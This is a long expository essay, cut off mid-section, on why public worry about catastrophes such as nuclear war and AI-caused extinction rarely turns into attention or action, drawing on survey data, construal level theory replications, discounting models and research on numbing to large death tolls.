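# How the fear of catastrophe competes with immediate concerns for attention

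## Attention, worry, priority and action

People can believe a catastrophe is possible, feel troubled when somebody mentions it, and still give it almost none of their time. They go to work and vote based on prices. Researchers have documented this pattern since the first surveys after Hiroshima, mostly for nuclear war and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI).

An existential threat is a possible event that would kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. It usually competes for attention with present-day harm, which is damage already happening or close at hand, such as job loss, discrimination, fraud or disinformation. A nuclear war might not meet the strict definition of an existential threat, but survey respondents tended to picture it as one ("Nobody left," one told an interviewer). The nuclear surveys are therefore a long record of how ordinary people live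 with the idea of an existential threat.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) draws on more than fifty studies of American adults. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. From these figures, Fiske inferred that people were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, odds that would badly upset anyone who heard them from a doctor. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about nuclear war, and Fiske writes that "most people do nothing" about it.

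In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that a quarter of 3,008 registered voters polled both thought AI could drive humanity extinct and left AI out of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this finding, because a voter can leave AI out of her top two issues and still care about it a good deal.

### What "concern" can mean

The word "concern" covers at least five things. Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks an event is. Worry is an unpleasant feeling about a possible harm, and it can persist while her attention is elsewhere. Attention is the time and thought that a person, newspaper or legislature gives to a subject. Priority is the rank a person gives the subject when it must compete with others, as in a vote or a budget. Action is what she does about it, such as writing a letter, donating or changing her plans.

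Salience is a related term for how readily a subject comes to mind without prompting, though political writers often use it to mean priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI, defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems people think important. Coming to mind readily and having priority usually go together, but people can think of a subject every day and still never put it first when they set budgets.

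The same sample can look quite different depending on which of the five a pollster picks. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of the population agreed, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. But 68% worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or not at all. That question covered AI's effects in general, so it doesn't measure worry about extinction alone. In a larger survey in early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that worry had risen somewhat, but 56% still chose one of the two lowest answers.

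The 2023 sample came from people who sign up to take surveys, and Rethink Priorities adjusted it to match the population. Some researchers distrust such samples even after careful adjustment. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves them out of a comparison of AI surveys because they can give very biased results. The 2023 figures still bear on Fiske's puzzle, because the mean estimate of extinction risk was 26%, well above the median, and the most common answer was about 1%. If the Pittsburgh guesses about nuclear war were similarly skewed, the typical resident thought war much less likely than one in three, and the resident's calm is less strange than the multiplication suggests.

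People can also start thinking more about a threat without changing their opinions about it. In November 1983 an American network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. According to the studies that Fiske reviewed, people thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, even if they had not watched the film, probably because of the heavy press coverage. The effect faded within several weeks, and repeated studies found no change in people's views on nuclear policy. Antinuclear activists also differed from everybody else more in attention than in opinion. Their attitudes were only somewhat stronger, but they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day.

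### One respondent, five measures

Joan, a hypothetical respondent, dispatches school buses. She thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone this century, and she finds the idea horrible.

A pollster phones Joan and asks her to rate how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival. She says "somewhat concerned", which puts her among the alarmed, along with the 73% of Americans who gave that answer or a stronger one in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question doesn't require her to weigh AI against any other problem. Her answer is also ambiguous, since somebody who puts extinction at one in a million could say "very concerned" and mean only that extinction would be very bad. The available answers affect the results too. Roser points out that when the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer on AI, 37% of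 people took it, and a scale that runs from "very" to "not at all" with no midpoint has no answer that fits an undecided person.

Statements that people accept or reject have a similar weakness, because a count of those who disagree doesn't show whether they disagree about likelihood or priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons of people who had rejected the extinction statement. Of these people, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others allowed that AI might become a threat later but thought other dangers were more imminent.

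The pollster next asks Joan the question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series still has a reading for nearly every month. Joan has no list to choose from, and her answer, "prices", now makes her look indifferent to extinction.

*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) explained that Joan's answer combines how important an issue is to her (I) with how much of a problem it is at the moment (P), so nobody should read it as a measure of importance alone. P is the gap between what she wants and what she is getting, and in theory she names the issue with the largest I × P. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives AI extinction an importance of 0.5 and prices 0.3. Nothing has yet gone wrong with AI in her own life, so its problem score is 4, while prices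 have been climbing and score 8. The products are 2.0 for AI and 2.4 for prices, so she names prices even though she thinks AI matters more. If inflation eases and the problem score for prices drops to 5, their product falls to 1.5, and she names AI even though her view of it hasn't changed.

Wlezien found this sort of movement in Gallup's data from 1973 to 2000. Americans named the economy as the most important problem more often when the leading economic indicators worsened. Replacing "problem" with "issue" doesn't help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers to that version also mostly follow how bad things are, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". When respondents can give only one answer, a rise in one issue's share must also lower the combined share of the others, so the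 question is hard to use as evidence for the hypotheses that people have a finite pool of worry or attention.

Gallup's wording limits the answer to one country and the present day, and both limits make people less likely to name existential threats. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested how much these limits matter. In September 2009, when the American economy was in serious trouble, they randomly assigned 906 adults to one of four versions of the question. The table gives the share whose first answer was the economy or the environment.

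| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important problem, country, today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem, world, today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem, world, future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious problem, world, future, if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later found much the same result, with 2% naming the environment under the first wording and 21% under the last. The final condition is meant to include people who think a danger is grave but expect society to deal with it in time. Joan would answer "AI" to that version.

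The first and last rows both reflect real public priorities. Yeager and colleagues found that 76% of the telephone sample wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into such future problems, so the concern in the last row was serious. But the new wording leaves out immediate concerns such as this month's bills, which still compete with future problems in a vote or a budget. Yeager and colleagues recommend that surveys include both versions, which seems right.

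A forced choice makes the respondent pick from a list or a pair. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* tracker uses a list. Before June 2025, people rated every issue separately and then chose among those they had rated equally important. Since then they have seen all the issues together. Joan's choice will depend heavily on the other options. In the Quinnipiac poll, people chose harm from humans using AI over harm from autonomous AI agents by 52% to 33%. A campaigner can learn from this which of the two fears is more common, but not how either would compare with worry about the rent.

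Counts of news stories, posts or searches come closest to measuring attention, because they record what people did without a pollster's prompting. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, while searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low, even after prominent public warnings in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. The paper was written by campaigners making a case against extinction messaging. Search counts also miss some worry, since a person may lie awake over AI extinction but never search for it because she isn't looking for information. Counts of news stories are an even less direct measure of such worry, because they record what editors chose to print.

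Joan has written no letters about AI, given no money and signed nothing. In Fiske's data, 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and hardly any of them did those things either. But Fiske also says that most people do almost nothing about politics beyond voting, and that some don't vote. We could infer more from Joan's inaction on AI if she had written letters about school funding. She may also think that nothing she did would help. Even her vote is hard to interpret, because some researchers question how well the importance people claim for an issue predicts how they vote, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

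Joan was honest in both her rating and her spending, but an analyst would call her alarmed from the rating alone and indifferent from her bank statements alone.

### Abstract threats and future threats

How concrete a threat is and how soon it will arrive are separate properties, though discussions of existential threats often treat "abstract" and "future" as the same thing. A pension shortfall may be thirty years away, but it is concrete because a worker can calculate how much will be missing each month and which bills she won't be able to pay. A slow loss of privacy is abstract even though it is happening now, since few people could name the day it happened to them or say how it harmed them.

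An abstract harm can still draw wide concern, at least when a survey asks people to rate their concern. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 83% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy, and 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

Anyone trying to change how much attention a threat gets can change how close it is in time without changing how easily people can picture it, or the other way round. *The Day After* replaced a vague picture of nuclear war with a detailed one, without bringing the war any nearer in time. Before the film, the images that people described to Fiske's interviewers had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. Afterwards, people in other studies had grown more pessimistic about particular things such as food supplies, shelters and medical care.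 A forecast that moves a catastrophe from 2100 to 2030 brings it closer but leaves it just as hard to picture.

Comparisons between extinction and everyday harms usually vary both how near the harm is in time and how easy it is to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with "proximate harms" such as job losses, which are nearer and easier to imagine, and which people may also think are more likely. Any of these differences could explain a stronger response to the message about jobs.

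Three questions follow. What makes a threat salient enough that Joan thinks of it before a pollster phones? Does a new worry displace an old one, or can she have both? And if she becomes afraid, will she do anything about the threat?

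## Psychological distance

Joan doesn't think about AI extinction until a pollster phones, and a popular explanation is that extinction feels far away to her. Psychologists call this feeling psychological distance. An event can feel remote to her because it is decades away, will happen in another country, will happen to people unlike her, or may never happen.

The psychologists Trope and Liberman built a general theory on these four distances (temporal, spatial, social and hypothetical) in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They start from the point that people can directly experience only what is happening to them here and now. People have to construct everything else in their minds, and Trope and Liberman call these mental constructions construals. In their theory, the further something is from a person's direct experience on any of the four distances, the more abstract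 the construal.

For example, in spring, when Joan considers next year's bus timetable, she thinks about getting children to school safely and on time. The night before term starts, she thinks about which driver is off sick and whether the road by the river has flooded.

According to *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper on hikers affected by wildfires, hypothetical distance covers both the gap between probable and improbable events and the gap between real and imagined things. A person might think a burglary is improbable but still find the prospect entirely real.

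If Trope and Liberman are right, a catastrophe forecast for 2100 seems vague partly because it is so far off, and people would find it easier to picture if the forecast changed to 2030.

### Does distance make things abstract?

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, such as locking a door. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year. For each activity they chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. The gap between the groups was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment, but with so few people the plausible range ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

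Hundreds of experiments followed. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 78 laboratories that repeated the 1998 experiment and a 2006 experiment on spatial distance, and ran two new ones with a similar design. There were 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

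| Distance | What participants imagined | Original experiment | Calderon and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Moving to a home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend move, with a 95% or 5% chance of the move happening | None | 0.03 |
| Social | Activities of a similar or dissimilar person | None | −0.27 |

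An effect of 0.08 is tiny. People imagining next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people imagining tomorrow chose 9.09. The social result was the opposite of the prediction, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how flattering the descriptions were. The abstract ones tended to sound more flattering, so participants picked them for people like themselves. Participants did notice the distances. People from the other experiments rated how far away "tomorrow" and "next year" felt, and their ratings differed by about one standard deviation. For the 5% and 95% chances, the difference was about two.

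The older experiments were mostly too small to find effects of this size. Calderon and colleagues calculated that an experiment would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the median earlier experiment had 70. So many positive results from such small samples suggest that many failed experiments went unpublished.

A commentary defending the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the results to inattentive participants, poor translations, people answering in a non-native language, and confusing or weak manipulations. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of time. The complaint about inattention has some basis, since 17% of participants couldn't correctly say what the researchers had asked them to imagine. But excluding those people left the estimate for time unchanged at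 0.08.

*Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, offers better evidence for the defence because the researchers did more to make the distance vivid. Their 485 Californian students identified the date one day or one year ahead, then spent a minute imagining their lives at that point. The students who imagined next year chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, against 12.60 for the others, an effect size of 0.28. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't have chosen one afterwards to produce this result. They also list an unpublished experiment with 897 people in which the effect went the other way.

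All of these results depend on one questionnaire, which captures only part of what Trope and Liberman meant by abstraction. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) avoided this problem by repeating 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with two and a half times as many people as the original, and 19 failed to replicate.

Imagining next year instead of tomorrow probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, at least when they put some effort into imagining it. The evidence for the other three distances is weaker. Nobody in the 1998 experiment or its repeats had to imagine a catastrophe or a date more than a year away, so the effect could be larger for 2100. But the current evidence suggests that a catastrophe forecast for 2030 would be almost as hard to picture as one forecast for 2100.

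### Bringing climate change closer

A simpler version of the idea is that people neglect what feels far away, so campaigners should make it feel close. This version doesn't depend on abstraction, and climate researchers have tested it many times.

*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) reports a survey that asked 1,822 people in Britain about all four distances in early 2010. Of these, 41% thought Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change, and very few thought the effects were more than fifty years away or would never come. About 53% expected climate change to affect their local area. Answers on social distance were mixed, with 46% thinking climate change would mostly affect developing countries and 45% expecting a big impact on people like themselves. Respondents were least sure about what would happen, and 70% agreed that the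 effects were uncertain.

People who saw climate change as closer were more concerned about it. Together the distance measures accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern. This is weaker support for the simple version than it looks, because the measures of hypothetical distance included whether people thought climate change was really happening and whether they thought it was being exaggerated. Someone who thinks a threat is exaggerated will be less concerned about it, and calling that belief "distance" adds little. A single survey also can't show which came first, since people who are already worried may come to see the threat as closer.

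Distance was less clearly linked to action. Respondents who expected developing countries to suffer most were no more concerned than others, but they were more willing to cut their own energy use, perhaps because they felt they owed something to people who had done less to cause the problem.

If closeness causes action, making climate change feel closer should produce more action. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, found only four earlier experiments that had tried this, and none clearly supported the idea. In one, British students who saw maps and photographs of flooding in the UK had the same attitudes to reducing climate change as those who saw flooding in continental Europe. In the most encouraging one, Canadians who saw a poster about local effects became more engaged than people who saw no poster, but the researchers never directly compared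 the local posters with the study's poster about global effects. Some of the local posters showed forest fires or beetle infestations, while the global one showed rising seas, so the kind of damage may have mattered more than where it happened.

Brügger and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because construal level theory predicts that distance will change what people base their decisions on, not that closeness will motivate them. In their two experiments, people who read about climate change close to home relied more on how afraid they felt, and people who read about it as a global problem relied more on how sceptical they were. If that is right, bringing a threat closer would motivate frightened people more than calm ones and might not change the average. The evidence is patchy, though. The pattern for fear appeared when the researchers used participants' own reports of fear, but not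 when they used the levels of fear they had tried to induce.

*A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) covered 84 studies, 51 of them experiments. In some, closeness increased support for climate policies or willingness to act, in others it reduced them, and in others it made no difference. Some of this disagreement may come from the methods. The most common approach was to show people near or distant effects of climate change, and 23 studies of this kind checked whether participants had come to see climate change as closer or more concrete. Only 13 of these succeeded for every type of distance they tried to change. Researchers also defined the distant future differently, as the next ten years in one study and the end of the century in another.

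Keller and colleagues also describe interviews with residents of a flood-prone area, some of whom found the consequences of climate change so overwhelming that they deliberately kept it at a distance to cope with their worry. In a survey, these people would appear to see the threat as remote, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that it didn't trouble them.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, a review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), contradicts another assumption of the simple version, that most people see climate change as remote. In most of the 27 opinion polls it covered from around the world, the majority thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had already begun. People who saw it as more distant didn't reliably do less about it, and the 30 studies that tried to change how distant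 it seemed gave very little evidence of any effect on action. Ben Newell, a psychologist who summarised the review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), admits that he has often used the idea of distance in talks because it gets people's attention. He now thinks researchers should stop treating distance as a barrier to action.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The intervention that aimed to make climate change feel closer was the most effective at raising belief that climate change threatens society, according to *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*. Another, which aimed to make people feel connected to later generations, increased policy support the most.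 Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) found that reducing psychological distance made people more motivated to exert effort against climate change.

These results suggest that making a threat seem closer can help people believe in it. But ranking first out of eleven doesn't mean that an intervention had a large effect, and people who believe in a threat may still not give it time or money. Most people already believe that climate change is happening, so there may be little room to increase that belief. Far fewer are convinced that AI could kill everyone, so a campaign that made extinction seem closer might have more room to change minds, though these experiments didn't test that.

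### Discounting

Time could also reduce concern without making anything vaguer. Joan may picture a future loss perfectly well and simply count it for less because it comes later. Economists call this discounting, and their standard formula for it is exponential:

V = A / (1 + r)^t

Here A is the size of the loss, t is the number of years until it happens, r is the yearly discount rate, and V is how much the loss counts today. Each year of delay reduces V by the same proportion.

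People don't seem to behave this way. Research that Spence and colleagues cite found that people discount sharply between now and later, but much less between two dates that are both in the future. A hyperbolic formula fits this pattern better:

V = A / (1 + kt)

The constant k sets how steep the discounting is. If k is 0.1, the first year of delay reduces the weight of a loss by about 9%, but the thirtieth reduces the remaining weight by only about 2.5%. The table shows how much a loss of 100 counts today under each formula, using illustrative values of 5% for the rate in the first and 0.1 for k in the second.

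| Years until the loss | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 82 | 71 |
| 10 | 61 | 50 |
| 30 | 23 | 25 |

The two formulas nearly agree at thirty years, but under the hyperbolic one, people can abandon a plan simply because time has passed. Suppose a government could pay 60 in 2046 to prevent a loss of 100 in 2056. To a hyperbolic discounter in 2026, the payment counts as 20 and the loss as 25, so she supports the plan. In 2046, the payment counts as the full 60 and the loss, still ten years off, counts as 50, so she now prefers to wait. An exponential discounter at 5% would think the payment barely worth making in both 2026 and 2046.

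Hyperbolic discounting could therefore explain why people who understand the danger of a distant catastrophe and sincerely support preparing for it still keep putting off the preparations. This explanation works best for threats that are far off and expensive to prevent.

### When the catastrophe is only a few years away

If Joan imagines AI killing everyone in about 2090 and discounts the future exponentially at 5% a year, the loss counts for about 4% of what it would count for today. That would explain most of her lack of interest. People answering a survey question about extinction "by 2100" can imagine a similarly distant date.

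Some forecasts, such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), give a much closer date. If Joan expects a catastrophe in four years, it still counts for 82 under the exponential formula and 71 under the hyperbolic one. To bring it down to 5, she would need an exponential discount rate of about 111% a year. At that rate, a loss a year away would count for less than half its size, and she would hardly bother to pay into a pension or get the buses serviced. If she does these things and accepts the four-year forecast, the date can't explain why she doesn't think about AI.

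Attitudes to nuclear war support the same conclusion. Missiles could have arrived at any time in the early 1980s, yet the typical adult Fiske described seldom worried about them.

Spatial and social distance can't explain much of the neglect either. Climate change does more damage in some places than in others, so a person in Britain can reasonably think that it will mostly hurt somebody else. An event that kills all humans would kill that person and everyone they know, wherever they live. So if psychological distance explains why people neglect a catastrophe forecast within a few years, it must be because of hypothetical distance.

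Many people may spend their time on other things simply because they think extinction is improbable, which is the ordinary part of hypothetical distance. The most common estimate in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies in which both experts and the public thought catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Weighting a loss of 100 by a 1% chance reduces it to 1, while a four-year delay reduces it only to 82 or 71. People who think the odds are this low may be wrong about AI, but we don't need a special theory of attention to explain their priorities.

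Joan's neglect is harder to explain because she puts the chance of extinction at one in ten. Even if she thought all of that risk lay four years away, the expected loss would be about 8 on a scale where 100 is the death of everyone. People buy fire insurance against much smaller chances of much smaller losses. If hypothetical distance explains her neglect, it must be because extinction still seems imaginary to her, even though she can give a pollster a number.

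Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which they think makes a scenario such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. They also describe an AI takeover as unprecedented and "quite abstract". These are reasonable guesses, but the research they cite on growth is about how people think in general. It doesn't show that people who ignore the risk of extinction from AI do so because it feels unreal.

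Construal level theory doesn't do much to explain why people ignore unlikely threats. According to the theory, they would do so because improbable events seem abstract. But when Calderon and colleagues changed the chance of an event from 95% to 5%, people's descriptions hardly became more abstract. If low odds lead people to ignore a threat, it's probably not by making the threat seem abstract.

This explanation also risks being circular. If the only sign that extinction feels unreal to Joan is that she ignores it, saying that it feels unreal just describes her neglect again. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as an event that makes a threat feel more real and draws more attention to it while people's estimates of the odds stay the same. *The Day After* comes close, since it drew attention to nuclear war without changing people's views on policy. But the film could draw on real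 nuclear attacks on two cities. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale, and this lack of precedent may do more than distance to keep extinction out of Joan's mind.

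## Threats without precedent and losses too large to picture

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. In a study they reported in 1973, they asked people whether R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people said the first, because words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park", but R is more common in third place.

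People use the same shortcut to judge dangers. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between such errors and the deaths that two newspapers reported.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied this research to human extinction. He suggested that people may underestimate the chance of extinction because nobody can remember one. His closest evidence comes from floods. People often refuse flood insurance even when a subsidy makes it a bargain, and Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience", preparing only for floods as bad as the recent ones.

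People don't put the chance of extinction near zero, as we would expect if they judged it in this way. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans for the chance that humans will go extinct within a hundred years. The median answer was 5%, and in a Chinese sample it was 15%. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, in which the median was 6%.

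Lay estimates vary too much with the question for these numbers to refute Yudkowsky. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI alone was three times what Coleman's American respondents gave for extinction from any cause. In an older survey, only 3.1% of people expected extinction within a century. Many respondents have probably never considered the question before and give a number because somebody asked for one.

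The ease of recalling examples may affect how often people think about a risk more than how likely they judge it to be. Someone can tell a pollster that the odds of a catastrophe are "one in ten" even though nothing in an ordinary week reminds them of it. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* comes close to measuring how readily people think of AI as a threat. The group asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and counted anyone who wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware. About a quarter did. The question had already raised the subject of extinction, so the share who think of AI extinction unprompted is presumably much smaller.

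People can, however, recall catastrophes they have seen in films. Yudkowsky complained that news stories about AI cite the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, as if they were a historical precedent. Many people also have religious images of the end. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports that a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime. According to the news site PsyPost, the researchers' questionnaire covers whether humans or a divine force will bring about the end, and whether the end will be good or bad. Somebody who expects God to end the world and put everything right has a vivid picture of the end, but it gives her no particular reason to worry about AI companies.

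### Dread

Availability doesn't explain why people are sometimes terrified of things that have hardly ever happened. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, including bicycles and nuclear power, on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings. A hazard scored high on dread if people saw it as uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. It scored high on unknown risk if it seemed new, invisible or poorly understood. In a 1987 review, Slovic reported that dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, although it had killed far fewer Americans than cars had.

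Extinction caused by AI would presumably score near the top of both. But people's feelings about AI can also make it seem safer, because people use how good or bad something feels to judge other things about it, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Finucane and colleagues (2000) in which people who learned that a technology had large benefits came to think it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. The effect was stronger when they had to answer quickly. Yudkowsky says he once expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety".

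Availability draws people's attention away from an unfamiliar catastrophe, while dread draws it back. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether something has already brought the catastrophe to mind. Unprompted, people think about what they have recently seen or heard, so availability should determine how they answer Gallup's open question. Once a pollster or a film describes the threat, dread should have the stronger effect, except perhaps among people who like the technology. This would explain why most Americans tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned about extinction caused by AI, though hardly anybody searches for it, and why *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war for only a few weeks. But nobody designed those surveys to compare the effects of availability and dread, and other explanations fit the results too.

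### Feeling and the number of deaths

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s. He used the term "psychic numbing" for the way they had stopped feeling amid so much death, and later extended it to everybody who lives with nuclear weapons and feels nothing about them. Lifton thought people numbed themselves as a defence, to shut out a horror that would otherwise overwhelm them.

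Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, used the same term for something less dramatic. In his account, people have little to shut out, because large numbers never produce much feeling in the first place. He compared deaths to light, whose perceived brightness grows more slowly than its physical intensity:

ψ = Φ^β

Here Φ is the intensity of the light, ψ is how bright it looks, and β is an exponent that is usually below 1. If β is 0.5, a light that is four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If feelings about deaths follow a similar curve, each additional death adds less feeling than the one before.

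Experiments on what people would pay suggest that β can be very low. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and base the amount on that image. People are also fairly insensitive to scope when human lives are at stake. Carson and Mitchell (1995) found that a roughly 600-fold increase in the risk of death from drinking water raised what people would pay only from $3.78 to $15.23.

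The table applies some of these exponents to extinction. The last two come from fitting the formula to the water and bird payments.

| Exponent | Basis | Weight of eight billion deaths, if one death counts as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every death counts equally | 8 billion |
| 0.5 | Some studies of brightness | About 89,000 |
| 0.22 | Payments for safer water | About 150 |
| 0.02 | Payments to save birds | About 1.6 |

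The lower rows extrapolate from a few dollar amounts to numbers far beyond those in the experiments, so they shouldn't be taken literally. But they show that "people are numb to large numbers" can mean quite different things. With an exponent of 0.5, extinction would still outweigh any ordinary disaster many times over, so numbing of that strength couldn't explain much neglect. Extinction would barely outweigh a single death if the exponent were 0.02.

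Slovic thought the truth could be even worse than this curve, because compassion may fall as the number of victims rises. Much of his evidence came from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people at an American university five dollars each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of one little girl, and others had statistics about starvation in Africa. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

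Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to give more to individuals than to statistical victims. The lesson made their giving more consistent, but only because gifts to the girl fell to $1.36. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. In a later experiment, Small and colleagues put the statistics and one girl's story in the same letter, and people gave much less than when they read her story alone.

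In 2005 experiments that Slovic also relied on, Kogut and Ritov asked Israelis to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same, but people gave more to the single child. When people had to choose between helping one child and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

Later attempts to repeat this kind of result have mostly failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment by Small and colleagues, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no sign that people favour an identifiable victim. Their estimate suggested that any effect would be very small. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims,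 and unit asking in charitable giving*, an identified victim usually produced stronger emotion but not more willingness to donate. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims, but only when the donors were in a bad mood. People may well feel more for one child than for a million, but the evidence that this feeling determines how they act is now weak.

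Attempts to replicate a related finding have had mixed results. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more people were at risk. In one of their studies, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the other studies with 4,799 people. They replicated the first result in both attempts, but found the opposite of the second in all three, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk. *Pseudoinefficacy* reports that people also seem to pay more attention to the number of lives, and less to the proportion, when they can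 compare two programmes directly.

If people respond mainly to proportions, they should care more about extinction, because it kills 100% of everybody. It also has identifiable victims, including Joan, her family and all the children on her buses. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people react to the description of an event, and the words "extinction of humanity" don't mention any of these people. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Extinction would kill children too, so this pattern fits Yudkowsky's explanation, though it also fits others.

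News coverage suggests that pictures matter more than the death toll. Slovic notes that in 2004 the nightly news on the American network ABC gave the genocide in Darfur a total of 18 minutes, while NBC gave it five and CBS three. The Asian tsunami that December also killed a vast number of people, but it received intense coverage and more than $1 billion in private donations. Television crews could film the damage from the wave, while few reporters covered Darfur, and there is no footage of an extinction that hasn't happened.

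### How bad people think extinction is

Yudkowsky noted in his chapter that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks. A few now exist, but ORI's *The End of the World*, the outline of a research project that began in 2025, still calls the literature "scanty".

The best-known study is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

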